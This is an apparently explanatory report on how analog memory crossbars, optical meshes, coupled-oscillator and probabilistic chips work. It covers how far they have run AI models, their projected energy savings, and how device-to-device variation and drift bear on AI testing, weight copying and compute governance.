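# How analog, optical and oscillator-based AI hardware would affect AI testing and compute governance

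## What do AI rules and tests assume about hardware, and which machines differ?

Nearly all AI runs on digital chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A digital chip represents every number as a string of ones and zeros and changes those numbers by executing instructions. An analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and uses a physical process to do the arithmetic. The idea is old. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) mentions mechanical machines that predicted tides and computed the positions of celestial bodies. Interest has returned because AI uses a lot of energy, much of it to move numbers between memory and processor.

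"Non-digital hardware" means machines that compute with continuous physical quantities, either entirely or for their main operations. Those now under development multiply with electric current or interfering light, or compute with the timing of coupled oscillations, and most also contain digital parts. They matter for AI governance because today's laws, safety tests and monitoring proposals were developed around digital chips.

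### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes a list of numbers, which might stand for a piece of text or an image, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new list, in which every number is a weighted sum of the old ones. With two inputs and two outputs, a layer computes

y_1 = w_11 x_1 + w_12 x_2
y_2 = w_21 x_1 + w_22 x_2

The four w's are weights, the learned numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Arranged in a grid, they form a matrix, and the whole step is a matrix-vector multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so one pass takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. The numbers passed between layers are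 called activations.

In training, the developer repeatedly shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The standard method for finding those directions, backpropagation, works backwards from the output through all the layers. Inference is the use of the finished network, normally with its weights fixed. At scale, inference can account for more than 90% of the total energy and cost, according to Ulmann and colleagues, which makes it the main target for analog chips that compute inside their memory.

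### Four assumptions

According to *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026), digital computing has lasted since the 1940s partly because its way of encoding information and its basic operations do not depend on the underlying device. Engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors without changing the theory of computing. A voltage on a digital chip only has to fall clearly within the range for a one or the range for a zero, so small differences between transistors do not affect the result. AI governance relies on this separation of software from physics in four ways, mostly without mentioning it.

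The work of training a model can be counted. The size of the network and the amount of training data determine how many additions and multiplications are needed, and a developer can state the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications of digital arithmetic. Some laws use this total as a compute threshold, above which a model or its developer has extra duties. Proposed on-chip metering circuits, which would count a chip's operations so that others can check or limit the chip's use, also need a unit to count.

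The weights are also stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can make a bit-for-bit copy of the model. This is why a safety test of one copy can apply to every copy in service, and why developers who want to keep a model out of the wrong hands guard the file.

Evaluators also assume that the same input and settings will give the same result tomorrow or on another machine, apart from any randomness they add on purpose. GPUs fall slightly short of this because the order in which they add rounded numbers can change the last digits of the result. Engineers can suppress this arithmetic discrepancy, but doing so slows the computation somewhat.

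Finally, the values inside the model can be inspected, because every activation is stored in digital memory at some point during a run. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, can record any activation, change it, and see how the output changes.

### A memory crossbar

*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) divides non-digital hardware into two kinds. It calls machines isomorphic if they reproduce the mathematics of a neural network operation by operation, and gives the memory crossbar as an example. Other machines use whatever transformation a physical system naturally performs, and training adjusts that transformation.

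A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell's conductance, or how easily it passes current, represents one weight. Several kinds of memory cell can be used. In resistive memory, a conductive filament forms or breaks inside the material (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*). In phase-change memory, heat from electrical pulses switches the material between a crystalline and a disordered state, which have very different conductances. Intermediate states represent intermediate weights.

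To run a layer, the chip first turns each digital input into a voltage with a digital-to-analog converter and applies it to one wire of the grid. Ohm's law then does the multiplying: the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage across it. The currents from all the cells on a shared output wire flow together, and by Kirchhoff's current law they add. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) gives the result as

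I_i = Σ_j G_ij V_j

where V_j is the voltage for input j, G_ij the conductance that links input j to output i, and I_i the output current. If two cells on one output wire have conductances of 3 and 1, in suitable units, and receive voltages of 2 and 4, the wire carries 6 + 4 = 10. Every output wire does its own sum at the same moment, so *RACE-AIMC* (2026) can describe a full matrix-vector product as one physical step. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of each output wire turns the current back into a digital number.

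The energy saving comes from never moving the weights out of memory, but the converters reduce it. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall" (ADC stands for analog-to-digital converter): in networks with many layers, conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. An ideal design would keep the activations analog until the final output, but errors could then build up from layer to layer, and the signals would have to withstand them.

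Most current designs are therefore analog-digital hybrids. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for mixture-of-experts language models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The design puts most experts on analog crossbars and keeps those most sensitive to error on a digital processor. The parts of the model that process every piece of text, which typically hold only 5 to 6% of the parameters, also stay on the digital processor.

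### An optical mesh

Light can do the same multiplication. A light wave has an amplitude, the height of its crests, and a phase, its position in its cycle. The amplitude represents the number. The basic element is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which *LuxIA* (2025) describes as two beam splitters with programmable phase shifters. The first splitter divides the light between two paths. A phase shifter, often a tiny heater, delays the light on one path by an angle θ. The two waves meet again at the second splitter, where they reinforce each other if their crests align and cancel if crests meet troughs.

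If the splitters divide light evenly and light enters at only one side, the amplitude at one exit is the input times sin(θ/2) and the amplitude at the other is the input times cos(θ/2), ignoring a phase common to both. The heater setting therefore determines the multiplier. If light enters at both sides, each exit carries a weighted sum of the two inputs, which is a two-by-two version of the network layer above. A mesh of many interferometers extends this to larger matrices.

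A mesh without losses can only redistribute light among its channels. This is a unitary transformation, a kind of rotation that leaves total power unchanged, and most weight matrices are not unitary. In *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016) therefore used a standard factorisation of the weight matrix, M = UΣV*. Meshes can perform U and V* because both are unitary, and a row of adjustable attenuators can perform Σ because it only rescales each channel separately. Their chip had 56 interferometers and ran a two-layer network that distinguished four vowels. A conventional computer had calculated the weights beforehand, and electronics supplied the non-linear function between layers.

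*Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) describes a later chip that also performs the non-linear function on the chip itself. The light passes through three layers of six channels each and reaches a receiver only at the end, with no conversion to digital numbers between layers.

A crossbar cell holds one matrix entry, but a mesh with M channels has M² phase settings, and no single setting corresponds to a single entry, as *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (Popov, Straupe and Saygin, 2026) explains. Light reaches each exit by many routes, so the matrix depends on the settings collectively, and software has to calculate which combination yields the matrix the developer wants. The paper contrasts meshes with another optical design, banks of microrings, which are small ring-shaped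 light guides in which one control sets one entry.

### Coupled oscillators

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, and its phase is the angle it has reached in that cycle. *Introducing Un-0* (2026), in which the company Unconventional AI describes an image generator made of simulated oscillators, starts with the example of two metronomes on one table. Each has its own natural rate, but they also affect each other through the table. Depending on the strength and sign of that influence, they settle into the same phase, settle into opposite phases, or keep drifting relative to each other.

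The usual mathematical description is the Kuramoto model. For N oscillators,

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the phase of oscillator i, and the left side is how fast that phase advances. The natural frequency ω_i is how fast it would advance if the oscillator were alone. The coupling K_ij sets how strongly oscillator j pulls the phase of oscillator i toward its own, or pushes it away if K_ij is negative. Because of the sine, this effect is zero when the two phases are equal.

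Two oscillators are enough to see how this computes something. Suppose they pull on each other with equal strength K, and write φ for the gap θ_2 − θ_1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dφ/dt = (ω_2 − ω_1) − 2K sin φ

The phase gap φ stops changing when sin φ = (ω_2 − ω_1)/2K. If the natural frequencies differ by 1 and K is also 1, the pair locks with a gap of 30 degrees. If K is only 0.4, the equation has no solution, because a sine cannot exceed 1, and the gap never stops changing. The natural frequencies and K therefore determine whether the pair settles and at what gap. With thousands of oscillators, the settled pattern of phases can represent an answer.

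Allibhoy and Pasqualetti give the general picture for the case in which the frequency terms drop out and each pair of oscillators pulls equally in both directions. The equation then describes a descent on an energy landscape,

E(θ) = −½ Σ_i Σ_j K_ij cos(θ_j − θ_i)

and the phases move downhill much as a ball rolls into a valley. It may not be the deepest valley. Training shapes the landscape so that the valleys lie at useful answers.

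Oscillator designs differ in which terms training adjusts. The phases are the machine's changing state, comparable to activations. Un-0 learns both the couplings and the natural frequencies, and Unconventional AI calls the couplings the primary learnable parameters. In an experiment in *Contrastive learning in tunable dynamical systems* (2026), training changed the couplings between 100 oscillators with fixed, random natural frequencies until the network synchronised at a chosen frequency. *The Phase Is the Gradient* (2026) reports that training the natural frequencies is more effective in sparsely connected networks. The image generator in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) has no frequency term. It learns one set of couplings shared by all image classes, plus a bias on each oscillator that steers the result towards the requested class.

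These studies treat the oscillators as equations, which a digital computer can solve. In a physical machine, the devices would follow the equations directly. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti list electronic circuits, superconducting junctions, magnetic devices, coupled lasers and vibrating micromechanical parts as ways to build one. Such a machine starts from one set of phases and evolves continuously, rather than performing a series of matrix multiplications. Measuring the phases gives the output.

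### Neuromorphic does not mean analog

Writers often use "neuromorphic" for this whole field, which causes confusion because neuromorphic chips can be fully digital. The word describes chips modelled on the brain's organisation, with many small units that act as neurons, adjustable connections between them, memory close to computation, and often communication by brief pulses called spikes. Katti and colleagues list Intel's Loihi 2, IBM's TrueNorth and SpiNNaker2 as fully digital, while BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, and IBM's HERMES, a 64-core chip of phase-change crossbars, mix analog and digital signals. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025) adds NorthPole, IBM's successor to TrueNorth, and BrainChip's Akida to the digital group.

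Some neuromorphic chips are digital hardware. They may do their work in an unusual order, but their weights are bits in ordinary memory. An analog computer, such as one wired to solve a differential equation, need not resemble a brain. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats neuromorphic and analog computing as overlapping fields, neither of which contains the other.

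Some digital chips can also train on the device. Of the chips that *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) lists as able to do so, Loihi, Loihi 2, SpiNNaker and Akida are digital, and only BrainScaleS has analog circuits.

### Where the learned state comes from: steps A to D

For copying and testing, the physical principle of a machine often matters less than how the machine came by its weights. Four steps cover the range:

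- **A**: an analog chip that receives its weights from a digital master copy, a file of exact values that serves for every chip of the design.
- **B**: the same, with corrections that fit the individual chip.
- **C**: a device trained in place, so that its learned state suits its own flaws.
- **D**: a device that goes on learning while in use.

The steps do not depend on the hardware's physics. A crossbar can be at any step, and in principle so can an optical mesh or a network of oscillators.

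According to *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), developers usually train an analog network by building a digital twin, which is a software model of the device, training the twin with backpropagation, and transferring the resulting values to the device. If the twin models the general design rather than one particular chip, the chip is at step A. Shen and colleagues' vowel chip used values computed this way and identified 138 of 180 test sounds, compared with 165 in simulation. Developers can narrow such a gap by adding random noise during the simulated training, which teaches the network to tolerate errors. The chips are still at step A as long as they all receive the same file.

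Step B begins when someone measures the particular chip. Measurement helps because much of the error is a lasting property of the device. *RACE-AIMC* points out that real chips do not get a new set of flaws for every calculation. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues programmed 500 random matrices into their mesh and scored how closely the result matched the target, with 1 as a perfect match. Settings calculated for an ideal mesh scored 0.900 on average. Correcting for the chip's own errors, losses and stray heat raised the average to 0.987. Fischer and colleagues note that using a digital twin accurately typically requires calibrating it to the individual device, which is also step B.

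Specialists disagree about whether step A is good enough for practical use. Ulmann and colleagues think that at least the last part of a model's training has to happen on the same machine that will later use it. Chowdhury and colleagues designed their hybrid to avoid retraining, which they consider impractical for large mixture-of-experts models. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the hybrid works without retraining only if the most error-prone parts of the model stay digital.

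At step C the device takes part in its own training. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained the 132 adjustable settings of their optical chip this way. They changed all the settings at once by a small amount, each randomly up or down, and measured on the chip how the error changed. They then adjusted the settings to reduce the error and repeated the process. The chip reached 92.7% accuracy on a vowel test, the same as a digital model with the same number of weights.

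Physics-aware training is a hybrid method in which the device computes the outputs and a digital model calculates the corrections. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), an optical system trained this way classified vowels with 93% accuracy, while weights trained only in simulation did barely better than guessing. This method also belongs at step C, because the trained weights fit the device that produced the outputs.

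Other methods need no digital model. In equilibrium propagation, which Ulmann and colleagues describe for electrical networks, the circuit settles twice, once freely and once with its outputs pushed gently towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to how the voltage across its own device differed between the two runs.

Step C does not specify whether a digital record of the learned state exists. The optical chip's control electronics send its 132 settings to the phase shifters as 16-bit numbers, so a list of them is available, though they work best on that chip. In a network of memory cells that adjust themselves, the cells may be the only full record.

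At step D, training and inference are no longer separate, because the device changes in response to what it encounters. Momeni and colleagues describe a phase-change memory array that learned to recognise new classes of input one after another by programming its cells further each time. Stored analog values can drift after writing, and an operator who periodically restores them is trying to keep the model as it was, so recalibration alone does not put a device at step D.

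## How close is this hardware to running large AI models?

Analog chips have done part of the work of running a language model that has 8 billion parameters (learned numbers, mostly weights) and was trained on digital processors. Optical chips have run smaller networks. The best-known oscillator model and the language models designed for Extropic's probabilistic chips have so far run only on ordinary digital processors. The 100-fold and 1,000-fold energy savings in company announcements are estimates or goals.

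### What has run on physical chips

Microsoft's analog optical computer keeps its central calculation analog from start to finish, but it holds only 256 weights at a time. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a loop of light and electronics. The brightness of 16 tiny LEDs represents 16 numbers. Their light passes through a panel of pixels that represent the weights, and 16 detectors add up what arrives. Analog electronics apply the non-linear function and send the result back to the LEDs. Each trip round the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds and computes

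s_(t+1) = α s_t + β W tanh(s_t) + b + x

where s_t is the list of 16 numbers after t trips, W the weights, b a learned offset, x the input, and α and β scaling factors. After about nine trips the numbers stop changing, and the machine reads them out as the answer. Because every trip pulls the numbers towards the same resting point, the loop also counteracts some of its own noise.

A digital computer trained the network on a digital twin, a simulation of the machine. The optical computer then classified small images of handwritten digits and clothing, and the 256-weight version chose the same label as the twin for 99.8% of them. Digital layers prepare the input and interpret the output, and the input layer alone has 12,544 weights, far more than the optical part. For a network of 4,096 weights, the team ran sixteen 256-weight networks one after another. The result settles in about 180 nanoseconds,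 but the team sampled it for 6.4 microseconds, roughly 35 times as long, to reduce the noise.

The American company Lightmatter has run much larger networks with light. Its processor, described in *Nature* in 2025, has four photonic cores that each handle a 128 by 128 matrix. According to Physics World, it ran the image-recognition network ResNet and the language-processing model BERT. Nature Asia reports that it was about as accurate as electronic processors and that it generated Shakespeare-like text, classified film reviews and played Pac-Man. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026) explains that light carries the inputs in this hybrid design while electronics add up the products, which helps it come close to digital precision.

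In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter presents this processor as a look at what may come later, not as its current product, and identifies connecting millions of chips as today's problem. The production hardware it exhibited in 2025 came from its line of optical links between chips, according to *Building What Comes Next*. These links carry data between digital processors, which still do the arithmetic.

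The largest language models here ran on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips, described in *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Flash memory, the kind in USB sticks, stores a value as trapped electric charge, and a crossbar of flash cells can multiply as the previous section described. Each chip has an analog die with four flash cores, bonded to a digital die for control and communication. Software cuts every weight matrix into tiles, assigns each tile to a place in the cluster and moves weights from defective columns to spare ones. A database records these locations so the system can send activations to the right board, chip and array.

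The analog chips only multiply activations by the weight matrices inside each layer. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. Its attention steps compute how relevant each token is to the others, and its feed-forward steps process each token separately. Both use large weight matrices, which the flash cells store. Digital hardware still compares tokens with each other, computes the non-linear functions, and handles the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Feng and colleagues caution that their deployment diagram is not evidence that a complete model runs on the analog chips.

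The tested models had 45 million, 125 million and 8 billion parameters. The two largest were the open models Llama-3, which generates one token at a time, and LLaDA, a diffusion language model that starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over many rounds. Both lost accuracy on the chips, but by very different amounts.

In a November 2026 demonstration, the German company Q.ANT used light for a narrower task. Its optical processor and an AMD GPU together ran a large language model, according to the company's announcement in Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. In place of an attention layer, the optical processor computed Fourier transforms, which break a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A Fourier transform is a fixed calculation with no learned parameters, so this optical step holds none of the model's weights. The announcement gives no model size, accuracy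 or measured energy use. Q.ANT plans to sell systems with this processor in the second half of 2027.

### What exists only as a simulation

Un-0, Unconventional AI's image generator, starts with a large pool of simulated oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, whose phases encode the requested type of image, influences the pool's phases but is not influenced by them. After a set time, the program records the pool's phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels. SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) reports six versions, with 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators.

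Unconventional AI measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of features. If μ is the average of those lists and Σ their covariance, which records how the features vary and vary together, then

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

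where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Two sets with the same average and covariance score zero, and lower is better. On ImageNet 64×64, a collection of over 1.2 million small pictures, Un-0 scored 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators and 6.74 with 16,384, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. That is comparable to early versions of today's image generators, such as Google's BigGAN. The company accepts that conventional generators are still better, both in quality and in how much they achieve with a given number of parameters.

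Un-0's results support the conclusion that a network of oscillators can learn to produce recognisable images. Unconventional AI also writes that Un-0 validates the idea that AI can run more efficiently on physical systems, but Un-0 was simulated on digital chips, and such a simulation cannot measure how much energy an oscillator chip would use. According to The Next Web, the hardware does not exist yet. Wiring it would also be a problem, because a pool of 16,384 oscillators in which each one influences every other has about 268 million couplings.

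Language models could use oscillators for one step rather than for everything. Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, designed such a replacement for attention. Each token i has a free oscillator, and each token j has an anchor, a fixed reference direction r_j learned in training. A digital processor computes positive couplings w_ij from the text. The free oscillator then turns until it points along the weighted sum of the anchors,

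h_i = Σ_j w_ij r_j

and the closer it ends up to an anchor's direction, the more attention token i pays to that token. Ordinary oscillator networks can settle in several different states depending on where they start. Pasqualetti and Guo proved that this one has a single stable state whenever h_i is not zero.

In software tests, the design with ordinary phase oscillators beat standard attention by one percentage point at recognising spoken keywords. It did worse at predicting text. On the WikiText-2 collection, its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, was 11.09 higher than that of standard attention. The gap fell to 2.98 when each oscillator could point in any direction in a 32-dimensional space, but that takes a more complicated physical device than one with a single phase. The saving would also be partial, since a digital processor still has to compute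 a coupling for each pair of tokens and convert the final directions into attention weights.

### A language model for random bits

Extropic's chips are a borderline case of non-digital hardware. Their basic element, the pbit, always reads −1 or +1, like a digital bit, but it switches at random because of thermal noise in its transistors, and the values of its neighbours continuously adjust the odds. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduces Z1, a chip that uses less than one watt and has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 others. The company has finished the design, sent it for manufacture and plans early access in 2027. Users currently have the earlier X0 prototype, in a few dozen desktop systems.

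Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) explains how such a chip could run a language model. If a pbit's neighbours have the values h_j, the average of many readings of that pbit approaches

tanh(b + Σ_j J_j h_j)

where the couplings J_j and the bias b are adjustable. This is the calculation that one output of a neural network layer requires. Four pbits, counted as a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second, together represent one input number. With 16 connections per pbit, each output can therefore use only four inputs, whereas in an ordinary layer with 512 inputs every output uses all 512.

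Z1T is a family of models built around that restriction, and Extropic trained them on digital hardware. In related experiments, it trained GPT-2-style models with between 4 and 128 inputs per output, as well as fully connected ones, using up to 10^18 FLOP. The fully connected models generally performed better per operation. Extropic's case for sparse models is that each operation would take far less energy on Z1.

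The company has also released one Z1T model. mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)*, a conversion for Apple computers, produces exactly the same tokens as the original when both always choose the most likely next token. The model has four layers and about 1.24 billion parameters, nearly all of them in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Its output is short and repetitive.

All of these models were trained on digital processors. The table places each system on the scale from A (one digital master copy for every chip) to D (learning during use).

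| System | Work done on a physical non-digital device | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's optical computer | A network of 256 weights, or 16 such networks in turn | Probably B, because the twin closely reproduces one machine |
| Lightmatter's processor | Matrix multiplications for ResNet, BERT and other networks | A |
| Flash cluster | Multiplications by weight matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters | A, with chip-specific repairs for defective columns |
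| Q.ANT's processor | Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer | None for the optical step, which has no learned weights |
| Un-0 | None | A, if a future chip loads the released weights |
| Z1T | None on Z1 | A, if Z1 loads the released weights |

### What the energy claims compare

Extropic's headline figure of over 100-fold depends heavily on how busy the GPU is. The company estimates that a small Z1T model would use 294.52 nanojoules per token. It compares this with an Nvidia H100 GPU running the same model, on which it assumes the following energy use:

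| Share of the H100's peak speed in use | H100 energy per token | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 microjoules | 139-fold |
| 50% | 8.17 microjoules | 28-fold |
| 100% | 4.09 microjoules | 14-fold |

Extropic argues that very sparse models often leave a GPU mostly idle, and gives about 40% utilization as typical for the Llama 3 language models. The Z1 results in the comparison are projected from tests of similar pbits on X0. They exclude the energy used to move data between Z1 and its companion FPGA, a reconfigurable digital chip, and the comparison does not show how many Z1 chips the model would need.

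The estimate also omits the last step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Running that step on the FPGA raises the total to about 136.4 microjoules per token, more than 400 times the headline figure. The GPU figures omit the same step, so they can't be compared directly with this total. But if the GPU used as much energy for that step as the FPGA does, the 139-fold saving would shrink to about 1.3-fold. The step accounts for a smaller share of the energy in models with more layers, because more computation comes before it.

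Even without the last step, the FPGA accounts for 97% of the estimated energy. In any hybrid machine, the energy still used by digital chips limits the total saving. If digital chips still use 5% of the original energy, the saving cannot exceed 20-fold, however efficient the analog part is. A 1,000-fold saving requires moving work that accounts for at least 99.9% of the original energy use off the digital chips, or making the digital work much more efficient. Extropic hopes to approach a 1,000-fold saving with later chips that take over more of the FPGA's work.

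Unconventional AI's 1,000-fold saving is a design goal, not an estimate for a particular chip. Normal Computing, another company that builds chips around random physical fluctuations, has the same target. Its first chip, CN101, went from design to a first test in August 2025, but ARIA (2026), the British research agency that funds the project, describes the 1,000-fold gain as the goal of a longer roadmap.

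The efficiency projected for optical hardware is far higher than what a working optical processor has achieved. Kalinin and colleagues project 500 trillion operations per second per watt at 8-bit precision for a future version of their computer, over 100 times the efficiency of leading GPUs, which implies slightly less than 5 trillion for the GPUs. Lightmatter's working processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, according to Physics World, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. Its 16-bit operations are more demanding, but this figure doesn't suggest a large advantage over GPUs.

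Feng and colleagues report that their flash cluster uses 1.59 joules and takes 2.81 seconds to produce one LLaDA answer with 256 rounds of refinement. Doubling the rounds roughly doubles the energy and time, and brings the accuracy closer to that of the digital version. They give no GPU figures for the same task.

Planned tests may provide better evidence on Z1. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, partly to bring the first Z1 clusters into operation and test them on generative AI.

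### Why training is harder

Training on the devices themselves has involved much smaller networks, such as the 132-setting network on Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' optical chip. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* (2024) reports another optical device that was trained directly on the hardware to classify and group images of 112 by 112 pixels. Frontier language models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, over ten million times as much as the largest run in Extropic's experiments with sparse models, which used digital hardware.

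One obstacle is the time and energy it takes to convert between analog and digital signals. Microsoft's machine avoids most of this conversion by repeating the same small analog calculation and reading out only the final state. Reading out only the final state isn't enough for standard training, because backpropagation uses the activations of every layer to calculate corrections to the model's weights. An analog chip would have to convert and store all of these activations, or use a training method that doesn't need them.

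Precision is a second difficulty. Trained networks often work with coarse weights. Microsoft's machine uses 9 bits and Z1T uses 4. Training needs finer precision because it adds up many small corrections. A 9-bit weight has 512 levels, so if it ranges from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart. A correction of 0.0001 would be lost to rounding unless a digital memory kept a finer running total. On a probabilistic chip, more precision takes more time or more hardware, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many samples.

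Memory cells are often better suited to reading than to writing. The flash cluster needs to program its weights only once for inference, but training would change them at every step, and flash cells write slowly and wear out after a limited number of rewrites. The lithium niobate device can change a weight 60 billion times a second because it represents weights as rapid signals to a light modulator. These signals don't store the weights, so the weights have to be kept in a separate memory and sent to the modulator each time, which is the traffic that in-memory computing is meant to avoid.

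Capacity limits inference as well as training. Lightmatter's four cores hold 65,536 matrix entries at once, while BERT has more than 100 million weights, so the processor has to load a large model piece by piece. A chip that computes inside its memory can avoid reloading only if it has room for every weight. On Z1, each weight takes up four of the chip's roughly 2.1 million connections, so the chip can hold at most about 530,000 weights. Extropic plans a cluster with a billion pbits for 2027. If it fits as many weights per pbit as Z1, it could hold about 2 billion, a quarter of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter models that Feng and colleagues tested.

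## How much do two chips of the same design differ?

If an operator loads the same weights into two phase-change memory chips, each weight will typically differ between them by about 5% of the range a cell can hold. The difference is larger in some flash memory and smaller in the newest experimental cells. Published measurements across many chips are much scarcer for optical meshes, and scarcest for oscillator arrays.

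How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. An operator can measure a fixed error once and correct for it, but must repeat the correction if the error changes slowly. If the error is different on every run, the operator can only reduce it by averaging over several runs.

| How long the error lasts | Analog memory | Optical meshes | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed when the chip is made | Defective cells, differences between converters | Unwanted phase shifts, uneven beam splitters | Differences in natural frequency and coupling |
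| Fixed until the next write | Programming noise | Rounding of the phase settings | Rounding of the couplings |
| Changes over seconds to years | Drift, temperature | Temperature | Temperature, supply voltage |
| New at every run | Read noise | Noise in the light and the detectors | Timing noise, random starting phases |

### Writing a value into memory

Programming noise comes from the physics of the cell. *Bayes2IMC* (2024), which draws on measurements of more than 10,000 devices, attributes this noise in phase-change memory to randomness in how the material crystallises. The same electrical pulse therefore leaves different cells with different conductances.

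In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues programmed 10,000 cells to each of 11 target levels on a million-cell chip and read them about 25 seconds later. Even after a procedure that checked and corrected each cell, the median standard deviation in conductance was 0.94 microsiemens, or 3.8% of the 25-microsiemens range. If the errors on two chips are independent, the difference between two copies of a weight has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 5.4% of the range.

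The error also depends on the weight. Chowdhury and colleagues use a formula fitted to a 64-core phase-change chip,

σ = c_0 W_max + c_1 |W| + c_2 |W|²/W_max + c_3 |W|³/W_max²

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a weight W, W_max is the largest weight in the same column, and the c's are fitted constants. With the published constants, σ is 1.4% of W_max for a weight of zero and about 5% for a weight half as large as W_max.

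Feng and colleagues modelled the errors of their flash chips in a similar way, with a standard deviation that grows with the size of the weight. They report an effective error of 15% of the weight's own value. To check the model, they compared its distribution of multiplication errors with the one they measured on the chips, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ_x p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

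where p and q are the two distributions. D is zero if they are identical. The calibrated model scored 0.003, against 0.246 for an uncalibrated bell curve. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, report the same 0.003 for an error model based on measurements of hundreds of chips, which they tested on measurements kept out of the fit.

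A score this low means the model gets the typical sizes of the errors right, but it can't predict which cells will have them. Two chips can match the distribution almost perfectly and still have their largest errors in different weights. Feng and colleagues simulate the flash cluster with one random set of weight errors, which they keep for the whole test because the errors persist once a chip has been programmed.

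Reported errors are far smaller for molecular memristors, in which moving ions change how easily electrons pass through a thin film of a ruthenium compound. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (Larsh, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) bases a simulation on 75,000 earlier readings from 3,000 devices. The standard deviation between devices was 107.2 nanosiemens on a range of 5.90 millisiemens, or about 0.002%. This is about 2,000 times smaller than Joshi and colleagues' figure.

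One programming pulse raises the conductance by 359 nanosiemens on average, with a standard deviation of 31.9. Crossing the full range takes 16,520 pulses. If the errors of those pulses were independent, they would add up to a standard deviation of about 4,100 nanosiemens. The devices can have agreed to within 107 nanosiemens only if someone corrected them during writing or if the errors of successive pulses largely cancel.

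A few cells can't hold the right value. *4K-Memristor Analog-Grade Passive Crossbar Circuit* (2019) reports that 45 of the roughly 4,000 resistive cells in an array would not switch. On Joshi and colleagues' chip, 0.9% of the cells meant to hold a non-zero value did not reach their target when programmed. Each chip has its own fixed pattern of defects.

### Drift, temperature and reading

After a write, the disordered material in a phase-change cell slowly relaxes and conducts less. Joshi and colleagues describe this drift by

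G(t) = G(t_0) (t/t_0)^(−ν)

where G(t_0) is the conductance at some reference time t_0 after writing and ν sets how fast the cell drifts. With ν = 0.05, conductance falls by about 30% between one minute and one day, because 1,440^(−0.05) is roughly 0.70. Joshi and colleagues measured an average ν of about 0.06, which makes the loss 35%. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so drift slows down as a chip ages. A cell that loses 30% between its first minute and the end of its first day takes almost four years to lose the next 30%.

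Because ν varies from cell to cell, multiplying all the outputs by one number can't fully undo the drift. *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing* (2020) models ν with a standard deviation of 0.02. With that spread, a cell whose ν is one standard deviation above average conducts 14% less after a day than an average cell that started at the same value, and a cell one standard deviation below conducts 16% more. On these figures, uneven drift can cause a larger error within a day than programming noise did at the start.

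Newer cells drift much less. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) put a thin film of carbon next to the phase-change material, which gives the current a stable path around the disordered region. In one version, the median ν of 64 cells was 0.006, which corresponds to a loss of about 4% between one minute and one day.

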